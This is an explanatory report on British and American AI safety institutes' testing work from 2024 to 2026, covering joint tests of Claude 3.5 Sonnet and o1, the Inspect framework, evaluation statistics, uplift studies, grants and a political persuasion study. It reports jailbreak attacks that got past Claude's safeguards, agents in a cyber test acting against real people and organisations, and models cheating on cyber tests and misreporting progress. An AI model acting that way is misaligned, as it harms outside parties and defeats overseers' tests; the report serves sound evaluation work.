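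Existing attacks got past Claude's safeguards. UK AISI reused an attack it had developed for the June model without adapting it. In a single attempt, the new model complied with 78% of a public set of harmful requests and 72% of a private set about crime, which the institute had written with advice from the Home Office. With five attempts, the figures rose to 98% and 85%. When Claude worked as an agent, a simple attack raised its compliance from 13% to 84%. The upgrade had a mixed effect on the model's vulnerability, since one other attack worked better on the new version and another worked less well.

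US AISI rated answers from 1 to 5 for how much they would help with a harmful request. Without an attack, 98% of answers scored 1. Under each of four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5. The automatic marker was itself a version of Claude, which Anthropic had provided without the usual refusals so that it could mark harmful material. It gave the same score as staff on 32 of 50 answers and came within one point on 47. That agreement is close enough to show that the safeguards failed, but not to support fine comparisons between attacks.

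### OpenAI's o1

The o1 test covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. The version OpenAI supplied lacked some of the protections planned for release, so a safeguards test would have revealed little about the final product. The institutes compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's safety document, mentions the government tests but leaves out the results.

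The strongest result was on Cybench, where o1 solved 18 of the 40 exercises and the upgraded Claude solved 14. o1 solved every exercise that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography exercises that none of them had solved. This is only modest evidence that o1 was better than Claude, because their results differed on just four exercises. If the two models were equally good, the same one would solve all four about one time in eight.

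o1 had no such lead on UK AISI's hacking tasks. At non-expert level, it scored 79% and Claude scored 90%. The report gives inconsistent scores for o1 on the apprentice tasks, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. There were only 13 tasks at that level, so the difference is little more than one task.

In biology, o1 scored below human experts on four of the five sets of questions and about level with them on the fifth, which tested reading tables. But it matched the experts on the 33 cloning questions when US AISI asked each one 20 times and took the most common answer, which a user could also do.

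US AISI also rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to produce an answer instead of choosing from options. Scores generally fell, which suggests that the models had benefited from ruling out wrong choices. Part of the fall may have come from strict marking, since many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379. UK AISI again published no biology results.

The software results are harder to interpret because the early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output. In one group of tasks that involved potentially faulty tools, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for o1-preview, its less advanced predecessor. The early version's problems may explain much of this gap, and the released version could have done better.

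### Limits of time and access

Both reports probably underestimate what the models could do. The institutes had limited time with each model and warned that users would likely find ways to get more from it. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability in the time available. Both institutes also spent much less on each task than it would have cost to hire a human professional. Longer runs might have helped o1 in particular, because it kept solving new Cybench exercises late in its attempts, when the other models had mostly stopped making progress.

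Changes to the models took up some of the testing time. With o1, staff adjusted their software to cope with the early version's faults, ran all the tests, found further problems, and ran them all again. Neither report describes fine-tuning, although UK AISI had listed it among the forms of access that good testing requires.

In *Early lessons*, UK AISI proposed two ways to save time. The first, which it was already doing, was to plan each test and draft its report before the model arrived, so that staff could start at once. The second was to do most of the testing on an earlier model similar to the final one, but no one had worked out how similar the two must be for the results to carry over.

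Having few tasks creates uncertainty that more time would not remove. If a model solves a share *p* of *N* tasks, the standard error is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*N* − 1)). For o1 on Cybench, this is √(0.45 × 0.55/39), or 8 percentage points. Halving that error would take roughly four times as many tasks.

The standard error also does not account for changes in the test set-up. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 46% on US AISI's AI development tasks in November and 30% in December. US AISI had changed the limits on each attempt and left one task out of the later results, but the missing task explains only about two points of the fall. The rest of the fall must come from chance or other changes to the test, and is larger than the gap between the two Claude models in the November report. UK AISI later developed better statistical methods for problems like this.

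The institutes warned readers not to treat either report as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release. They also advised against using the scores to rank models. In the Claude test, for example, they had tuned their software mainly for Claude, which could have put the OpenAI models at a disadvantage.

### Weapons laboratories and security agencies

US AISI's biology tests measured ordinary research skills and avoided knowledge specific to biological weapons. Neither joint test measured knowledge of nuclear weapons. A civilian measurement agency can't easily write such tests alone, because much of the information needed to judge the answers is secret.

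On 20 November 2024, the day after publishing the Claude report, US AISI announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Institutes of Health. They included the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and ten national laboratories of the Energy Department, some of whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons. US AISI chaired the taskforce, and its members were to develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking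 part.

In the o1 test, cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the models' attempts at Cybench and gave opinions on how realistic the exercises were and what each model might be able to do in real operations. These opinions would have helped readers judge whether o1's 45% on Cybench mattered outside a competition, but the public report does not include them.

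## Shared testing software and statistical methods, 2024 to 2026

UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 for anyone to use and adapt. Sharing software saves work. According to UK AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, which introduced an add-on for testing AI models' hacking ability, teams that run such tests often rewrite much of their setup code for each new set of tasks. Sharing also makes results easier to check, because a second team can repeat a test without guessing how the first team built it.

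A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the questions or tasks, each with a correct answer or instructions for marking. The solver gets an answer from the model, either by sending it a single question or by running it as an agent that uses tools over many steps. The scorer marks the answer. *Inspect*, UK AISI's documentation for the framework, includes a short capture-the-flag exercise that uses all three parts.

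### One agent task from start to finish

The dataset contains a description of the exercise, the files it needs and the correct flag (the hidden text). Inspect starts an isolated Linux system, called a sandbox, and copies the files into it. The solver then gives the model instructions on what to look for and which tools it has. In this exercise, one tool runs system commands and the other runs Python programs.

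As in the 2024 joint tests, the model then sends commands and reads the output until it has a candidate for the flag. It can submit up to three answers. A limit of 30 messages stops a model that is making no progress, and testers can also limit time, cost and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

The scorer passes any attempt whose submitted answer contains the flag, however the model found it. Testers can see how the model found it in the log, which records the model's messages and commands. They can run the same exercise on another company's model by changing only the model's name in the command that starts the test. UK AISI also built in a way for people to attempt the same tasks for comparison.

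Evaluators need a sandbox because the agent under test chooses which commands to run, and nobody knows in advance what it will try. The model usually runs on its developer's computers, so the sandbox contains only the actions it takes through its tools. In August 2025 UK AISI released a Sandboxing Toolkit to help others set up these environments. It has since had to strengthen its own sandboxes, after agents in a cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

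### Shared tests and outside contributors

In November 2024 UK AISI launched Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for its Inspect framework. It built the collection with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire described dozens of tests in subjects such as coding, mathematics, cyber security and safeguards. The documentation now lists more than 200.

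*Inspect Evals* now accepts code only from contributors it has already approved, according to its package page. Others can keep a test on their own site and add it to a public register. This gives the maintainers less code to check, but users may have to judge the quality of registered tests themselves.

UK AISI also announced a bounty in November 2024 for new tests of dangerous abilities and for agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. A bounty can attract specialists who would never apply for a government job, but the institute still needs its own experts to judge the submissions.

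Several outside groups have built on Inspect. Meridian Labs, which develops the framework with UK AISI, made Inspect Scout for analysing logs. UK AISI also lists extensions by Transluce, Fulcrum Research and Arcadia Impact. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that governments, companies and academics around the world use its tools, but he gave no figures. The extensions are better evidence that others find the software useful, though they don't show how many people run it.

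Two of the newer tools help testers review logs, because hundreds of long attempts produce more than anyone could read. In early 2026 UK AISI published a step-by-step method for using Scout, which can search logs for refusals and other problems. In October it released Transect, which helps testers follow an agent's work, choose what to examine closely and check their interpretation against the log.

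In June 2026 UK AISI released a guide to its methods and parts of its other research software, which it describes in *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. A new institute could download Inspect in minutes, but learning to run large tests reliably takes much longer, so the guide may save more time than another tool would.

### Why a raw score misleads

Testers usually report a pass rate, such as the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. UK AISI staff describe several problems with this in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. Two models can have similar pass rates even though one is more likely to cause damage along the way or misreport its progress. A software fault can also make a task impossible, so that testers learn nothing about the model from its failure. Models also sometimes pass by cheating, and by July 2026 UK AISI had found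 models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

Even if every mark is correct, people can easily overestimate how precise a score is. Suppose a model tries 50 tasks 10 times each and succeeds in 60% of the 500 attempts. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval would extend about 4 points either side of the score.

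But repeated attempts at one task are not independent. A model that lacks the knowledge to solve a task will probably fail all ten times, so the tenth failure adds little information. Statisticians measure this with the within-task correlation, which is 0 if two attempts at the same task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if the model always gets the same result on the same task.

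With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, called the design effect. The 500 attempts provide about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 10 points either side. The model's true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be from 50% to 70%.

More attempts at the same tasks barely help, but more tasks help a lot. The table keeps the success rate at 60% and the correlation at 0.5:

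| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | ±10.1 points |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | ±9.6 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | ±7.4 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±4.3 points |

Creating a new task usually takes more work than repeating an old one. An expert may need days to write and check a realistic hacking exercise, while rerunning an existing one takes only computing time.

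The American and British institutes seem to have allowed for this problem in their 2024 joint tests. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 26.5% on Cybench had a standard error of 6.6 points. If they had treated the model's 400 attempts as independent, the standard error would have been 2.2 points.

### Two meanings of accuracy

The right interval also depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

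In the example above, the interval for benchmark accuracy is about 3 points either side, because the tasks are fixed and the only uncertainty comes from variation between attempts. For generalized accuracy it is about 10 points, because a different 50 tasks might have been easier or harder. The simple calculation gave about 4 points, which is too wide for benchmark accuracy and too narrow for generalized accuracy.

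Safety testers usually need generalized accuracy because criminals would attack real systems, not the institute's practice ones. Even the wider interval is valid only if the tasks are a random sample of the problems that matter. In practice, people write the tasks they know how to build and score, and no formula can correct for any they leave out.

Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models on three public benchmarks with generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each model's ability. This can reveal differences that an average hides. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of questions on which the models averaged roughly 83%. A model tended to be consistently right or consistently wrong on a given question about simple tables, but its answers to the same question about logical fallacies varied more. Repeating the questions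 would therefore help more with the fallacies than with the tables.

The analysis also found that the difficulty labels on a set of science questions were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models. This matters because UK AISI grades its hacking tasks by level of human experience, with labels such as "apprentice". A model may fail some apprentice tasks and solve some expert ones, so these labels are an uncertain guide to what it will be able to do next.

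### Hierarchical models

UK AISI published its own statistical method, HiBayES, in May 2025. It uses hierarchical models to account for the layered structure of test data, in which attempts belong to tasks, tasks belong to subjects, and several models may attempt the same tasks.

Suppose an AI model solves both cryptography tasks in a test and 30 of the 60 other tasks. Its cryptography score is 100%, but two tasks provide little evidence. Using its overall score of 52% instead would miss any unusual skill at cryptography. A hierarchical statistical model uses partial pooling to give an estimate between the two scores. With so few cryptography tasks, the estimate stays close to the overall score, and it moves towards the cryptography score as more cryptography tasks are added.

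Partial pooling keeps testers from making too much of a lucky result. It could also make a real but isolated ability look less alarming, which is a serious drawback in safety testing. If a model unexpectedly succeeds at a dangerous task, testers should therefore write more tasks like it, even if the pooled estimate looks reassuring.

In one example, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. An average over all the questions would be about 78%, mainly because the test had five times as many reasoning questions. HiBayES put overall performance midway between the two subjects, with an interval wide enough to cover both, which is a useful warning that no single number describes the model well.

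The method also helps with safety thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a company that starts to worry when a model answers 25% of a test correctly. A Bayesian analysis can estimate the probability that the true rate is above 25%, which makes more sense than treating 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. Officials can then decide how much risk they will accept.

The paper's rule for treating two models as equivalent is less convincing. Luettgau and colleagues apply it when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But a very wide interval can contain almost any narrow one, so testers could mistake a lack of data for evidence that the models are equally capable.

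Critics of Bayesian methods also object that the analyst must choose a prior, an assumption about likely results made before seeing the data. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a stated assumption is at least open to criticism. This is fair, but the choice of prior matters most when data are scarce, which is when the institute most wants to use the method. Solving one task could cost hundreds of dollars in 2025, so some tests had fewer than 20 results.

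### Checking AI graders

Language models that mark written answers make mistakes. Inspect's standard grader for factual answers uses the model under test to mark its own answers unless the tester chooses another model.

A small grading error rate can seriously distort results for rare abilities. If a grader passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the measured score for a model that is right half the time is 52.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. For a model that is right only 2% of the time, the measured score is about 12%, and most of the apparent successes are grading errors.

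Expert checks on a sample of the answers can reveal this problem. In 2025 UK AISI also published a statistical framework that assesses how reliable AI graders are while answering the main research question, such as which of two models is better. This avoids the common shortcut of checking the grader once and then treating its marks as exact. The experts will also disagree with each other on some answers, so their marks are not a perfect standard either.

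### Elicitation experiments

A score also depends on how hard the testers worked to get the model's best performance. In July 2025 UK AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments, which compare different prompts, tools and settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national institutes, also covers these experiments in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

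These experiments can exaggerate ability as well as reveal it. Suppose testers try ten equally good prompts, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will look about 8 points better than average through luck alone. The usual solution is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report its score on another, but this uses up tasks, which are already scarce. In safety testing, though, underestimating ability is still more dangerous than overestimating it.

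### Larger computing budgets

Until late 2025, extra computing during a test rarely changed the result much, because models tended to get stuck. UK AISI and Irregular, a security company, reran some of their private hacking tasks with much higher token limits and found that this had changed. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the share of tasks solved by roughly the same number of percentage points.

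A later study, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measured how the token budget affects time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher budget also made progress look faster, with a trend about 60% steeper among models released over the previous year.

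Long tasks need more tokens, so a low token limit cuts off the hardest ones first. UK AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated network for testing multi-step attacks. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that no model could complete it.

These budgets are large for testing but small for an attacker. In the March study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. By comparison, 20 hours of a specialist's work at $100 an hour would cost $2,000.

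Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why spending on computing can rise. Models may be taking on longer jobs, or they may be using more computing relative to what a person would cost for the same job. Only the second makes AI less competitive with human labour, so a large token count does not prove that an attack would be impractical.

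The benefit of extra computing varies greatly between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used Inspect to test six models on five public benchmarks. They compared each benchmark's usual budget, or the top of its usual range, with a larger one:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
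|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two gains in computing and software were small partly because the usual budgets were already high. That explanation does not apply to HealthBench, where the budget rose more than 600-fold with almost no effect. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the study used only 12 of its problems.

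Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and an attempt counted as correct if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they didn't. McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. The high scores therefore show what a model can achieve if someone can recognise the correct answer.

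That condition is often realistic in hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, but much less so in biology, where checking a plan may take weeks in a laboratory. So the case for very large budgets is strongest in cyber testing, and institutes shouldn't assume the same gains elsewhere.

UK AISI now tests models under several limits on the resources they can use and reports how their scores change with the limit. This makes comparisons over time fairer, but older results are hard to make comparable. In the 2024 joint tests, for example, models could exchange at most 100 messages in each attempt at a Cybench exercise.

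### Stopping a test early

At an average of $10 per attempt, the 500 attempts in the earlier example would cost $5,000 for each model. Some of those attempts are wasted because testers usually try every task the same number of times, even after the result is clear.

UK AISI's optstop, a free add-on for Inspect, ends part of a test when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch tried the method on a test with 200 questions and 10 planned attempts at each. It cut the 2,000 attempts by 57% to 97%, and UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the scores stayed the same.

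Stopping early can bias a result if testers stop when they like the score. A company that wanted to show its model was safe could keep testing until the score fell below a threshold and then stop. Optstop reduces this risk because testers set the required precision in advance, and the software records the reason for each decision. Testers also have to run tasks in random order, or the early results might reflect only the easy ones.

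Stopping a test early is most dangerous when the model rarely succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts has about a 95% chance of failing its first ten. Ten failures in a row look consistent, so a simple stopping rule might end the test before the model succeeds. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

The reported savings come from public benchmarks such as mathematics and science questions. Savings on long hacking tasks will probably be smaller, because testers already make fewer attempts at each one. Optstop has a "shadow mode", which runs the full test and reports what optstop would have saved. This seems a sensible way to start with tests of dangerous abilities.

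### Secret test data at NIST

Better statistics can't fix a test if the model has already seen the answers in training. In July 2026 NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation, which lets researchers test models in a protected environment on data that NIST keeps from developers. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the platform would grade performance in selected areas. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it, separately from CAISSI.

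Outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes or bias. They are also hard to keep secret when a closed model runs on its developer's computers. Like UK AISI, NIST would need either a promise from companies not to store the questions or a steady supply of new ones.

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST also announced draft guidance for other testers, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The draft covers how to run automated tests, while AI 800-3 covers how to analyse the results.

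### Uplift studies

An uplift study directly measures how much a model helps a person, who may misunderstand good advice or spot a mistake in bad advice. Automated tests don't measure this directly because they test what the model can do alone or with fixed tools.

On 24 November 2026, NIST published SP 2400-801, a draft guide to such studies, through CAISSI. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the public can comment until 22 February 2027. CAISSI was still issuing guidance on methods even though it had reportedly stopped publishing its research.

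The design of an uplift study starts with the threat. If officials are worried about novices, the participants should be novices, because experts might gain less from the model or use it better. Researchers can't ask people to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. They assign participants to two groups at random, so that differences in talent or effort even out. Both groups get the same time and internet access, but only one gets the model.

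People in the comparison group may secretly use a chatbot, which makes the model look less helpful than it is. People given the model may not know how to use it well, which also makes it look less helpful, so researchers often train them first. Researchers should keep markers unaware of who had the model. They should also decide what counts as success before they see any results, because otherwise they may pick whichever measure shows the largest effect.

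The number of participants limits how small an effect a study can detect. If 20% of people succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it, researchers need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the model raises success only to 30%, they need about 290 in each group. With 20 in each group, they could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 20% to 60%. A small study that finds no uplift is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

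Testing with human participants also costs much more than running automated attempts. If 160 participants each work for two days at $25 an hour, their pay comes to $64,000. An hour of expert marking for each, at $100 an hour, adds $16,000. The total of $80,000 is 16 times the cost of the 500 automated attempts, excluding researchers' salaries and any laboratory costs. Researchers can also easily rerun the benchmark on the next model, but they need new participants for every uplift study.

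Studies of short online tasks can be far larger. UK AISI's study of how AI models persuade people, published in *Science* in December 2025, had more than 76,000 participants. The institute has also run a pilot study of how much AI helps workers with common tasks. Laboratory work is harder to study on this scale because each participant needs equipment, supervision and days of time.

An uplift study can take months to organise and run, so a newer model may have replaced the one it tested before the results are ready. UK AISI's *HiBayES* suggests that statistical models could one day predict the results of uplift studies from automated tests. Researchers would first need enough uplift studies to check the predictions against, and would have to keep checking as AI models and people's skill in using them improved.

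## Grants, universities and fellowships, 2024 to 2026

Testing institutes need some research that their own staff lack the time or knowledge to do. An engineer who writes hacking tests will rarely know how a chemical plant prevents accidents or how to run an experiment on thousands of voters. Britain mainly pays outsiders for such work. Sometimes it commissions a single project. In 2024, for example, UK AISI funded the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about automating their own jobs. More often it holds an open competition for grants. The United States relies more on cooperation agreements, under which the partners receive no federal money.

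UK AISI opened three grant schemes in less than a year:

| Scheme | Applications opened | Winners announced | Applications | Awards | Size of each award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | 15 October 2024 | 3 April 2025 | Over 300 | 20 | Up to £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | 5 March 2025 | No public list | Over 100 by June 2025 | Not public | £50,000–£200,000 |
| Alignment Project | 30 July 2025 | 19 February 2026 | Over 800 | 60 | £50,000–£1 million |

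### Systemic Safety Grants

Ministers offered up to £8.5 million for this scheme at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. UK AISI uses "systemic" for risks that depend on how society uses AI as well as on what a model can do. For example, the institute's own tests might show that a model can help attack a power grid, while a systemic project would study how easily the grid would fail and how to strengthen it.

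Two branches of UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, ran the selection. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John of NCC Group, a cyber security company, then assessed these, and UK AISI made the final choice. This gave specialists real influence over the choice, but it took time. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* gave the end of January 2025 as the date for confirming the winners, but UK AISI announced them in April, more than ten months after the summit.

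Even at the maximum grant, 20 projects would cost £4 million, less than half of what ministers had offered. UK AISI had described this round as the first phase. Winners could also get continuing support, computing resources if they needed them, and contact with experts in AI and in particular industries, according to *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024).

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, won a grant to study how AI-generated disinformation could lead to public disorder after a security incident. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, is studying AI in high-hazard industries with a partner company. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is working out how to investigate AI failures and learn from them. These are sensible subjects to give to outsiders, since an AI institute has little reason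 to employ experts on riots or industrial accidents. UK AISI expected findings within about a year, but there are none on its public pages about the scheme, so it is hard to judge what the grants have achieved.

### The Challenge Fund

The £5 million Challenge Fund paid for research closer to UK AISI's own work, such as preventing misuse and keeping people in control of AI systems. It was open to universities and non-profits anywhere in the world. In *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, the UK government promised to name successful projects within 12 weeks.

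To move faster, UK AISI planned to answer a short first application within two to four weeks. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, shortlisted applicants would then spend about two weeks improving their proposals with a "research sponsor" from the institute, and hear the result within another four weeks. A sponsor can tell an academic which problems matter to people who test models, which is hard to learn from outside, but the arrangement also meant that the institute would help write the proposals it judged. Winners could work with UK AISI's experts, see their methods used in tests of real models and, in some cases, receive computing resources.

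Under the original terms, UK AISI paid researchers only when they finished their projects. It switched to monthly payments in arrears in June 2025, after applicants asked for changes. A small non-profit, unlike a large university, may struggle to pay even the first month's salaries before the first payment arrives.

Applications closed on 1 August 2025, according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site. UK AISI doesn't appear to have published a list of winners or results. Some secrecy may be reasonable for research on attacks, but it means outsiders can't tell what the £5 million paid for.

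### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project funds alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and remain under human control. It is the largest of the three schemes and the only one with a broad group of funders. It began with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026. The money came from public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

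The Alignment Project received 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The timetable in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week to sift them, or more than 100 a day. UK AISI shortlisted 101 applicants, who then had four weeks to work with a sponsor. This time a panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full proposals. The 60 winners received an average of about £450,000, more than twice the largest systemic grant.

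UK AISI's The Alignment Project also offers winners cloud computing, credits for commercial models, and regular advice from the institute's alignment researchers. Private investors may fund winners who want to turn their research into a product.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is using its grant to develop a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a system with no goals of its own should be less likely to deceive anyone.

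The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI. Unlike a human employee, an AI system can be built to forget, and they are studying whether controlling its memory could improve its behaviour. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible models current optimisers will produce. Their optimiser follows a known probability distribution, and the grant will fund larger-scale tests of it.

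All three projects were still plans when UK AISI announced them. They suit slow funding because none depends on a particular model. Nearly seven months passed between the scheme's launch and the public list of winners, which is long enough for developers to replace the models an applicant had proposed to test, whereas a mathematical result about incentives would still hold.

Researchers also need to know whether more money will follow. In February 2026 UK AISI said that applications for the next round would open that summer. It later said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, but that it expected to offer other academic grants. A doctorate usually takes three years or more, so a professor can't safely build a research group on a single round of funding.

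The companies' contributions create a conflict of interest, because UK AISI tests models made by some of them. The application rules let each funder score proposals by its own criteria, so a company could favour research that suits its products. The award to LawZero is some evidence against this, since LawZero wants to build systems with less agency while the leading companies are selling increasingly capable agents. It is reasonable to ask companies to pay, because they will benefit from better alignment methods. The arrangement would be safer if no funder could steer money away from research that might embarrass it.

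### The persuasion study

UK AISI also does joint research with universities, including a 2025 study of data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Its largest published collaboration tested how well AI models change people's political opinions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025 and reported three experiments with 19 models and more than 76,000 adults in Britain.

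Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model. The experiments covered 707 political issues. In the main treatment, the researchers told the model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or presenting evidence. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but on average they continued for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

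The difference between the two groups' final ratings measured persuasion. The table shows how much various changes added to it:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a written message from it | 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A reward model added to open models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
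| Ten times as much computing in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

The reward model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the participant's mind most, and the system sent that one. This made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to copy successful conversations had no significant effect. The small effect of personal information is reassuring for people who worry about messages tailored to each voter. The success of a laptop-sized model is not reassuring, because a developer can restrict its own chatbot but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

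Hackenburg and colleagues also used an AI model to check more than 466,000 factual claims, and compared its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, but those claims were often less accurate. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. UK AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they try to make more points.

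The most persuasive combination of methods had an estimated effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o in the first experiment, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original change.

Researchers at five institutions shared the work. Kobi Hackenburg, of UK AISI and the Oxford Internet Institute, worked on every stage from design to analysis. Christopher Summerfield of UK AISI and Oxford, Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics, Luke Hewitt of Stanford and David Rand of MIT helped design the experiments. Sid Black of UK AISI trained models with Hackenburg and Hewitt. Ed Saunders of UK AISI and Hause Lin of MIT ran the models for participants. The technology department and the Leverhulme Trust, a research charity, funded the work.

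The universities brought experience that UK AISI would have needed years to build. Tappin, Hewitt and Rand had already published an experiment together on tailored political messages. UK AISI brought engineers and public money, and the project used the Isambard-AI supercomputer at Bristol. Some of the models were far too large for an ordinary university laboratory to retrain. The researchers used closed models as the companies supplied them, so the collaboration did not depend on UK AISI's special access to companies.

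University involvement probably also made the study easier to trust, which matters because a government that secretly studied how to change its citizens' political opinions would deserve suspicion. Ethics committees at Oxford and MIT approved the research, as did a board at UK AISI. The researchers registered their plans in advance and released their code and summary data, but kept the conversations private to protect participants. However, the published methods could also help someone build a more persuasive chatbot.

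Later research supports some of the findings but raises doubts about how much they matter outside a survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour as well as opinions. But a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), found that covert persuasion had little effect over a longer period. This may be because people rarely spend nine minutes on a political argument unless they are paid to. The *Science* study is therefore best read as a capability evaluation under favourable conditions.

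### Fellowships inside the institute

Grants can pay for computing, but none of the three British schemes advertised access to unreleased models. A fellowship can provide that access by bringing the researcher into the institute. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has a stream run by UK AISI's red team in London. The stream, described in MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team*, offers participants a weekly hour with a mentor, use of the institute's computing, and access to frontier models that the public can't yet use.

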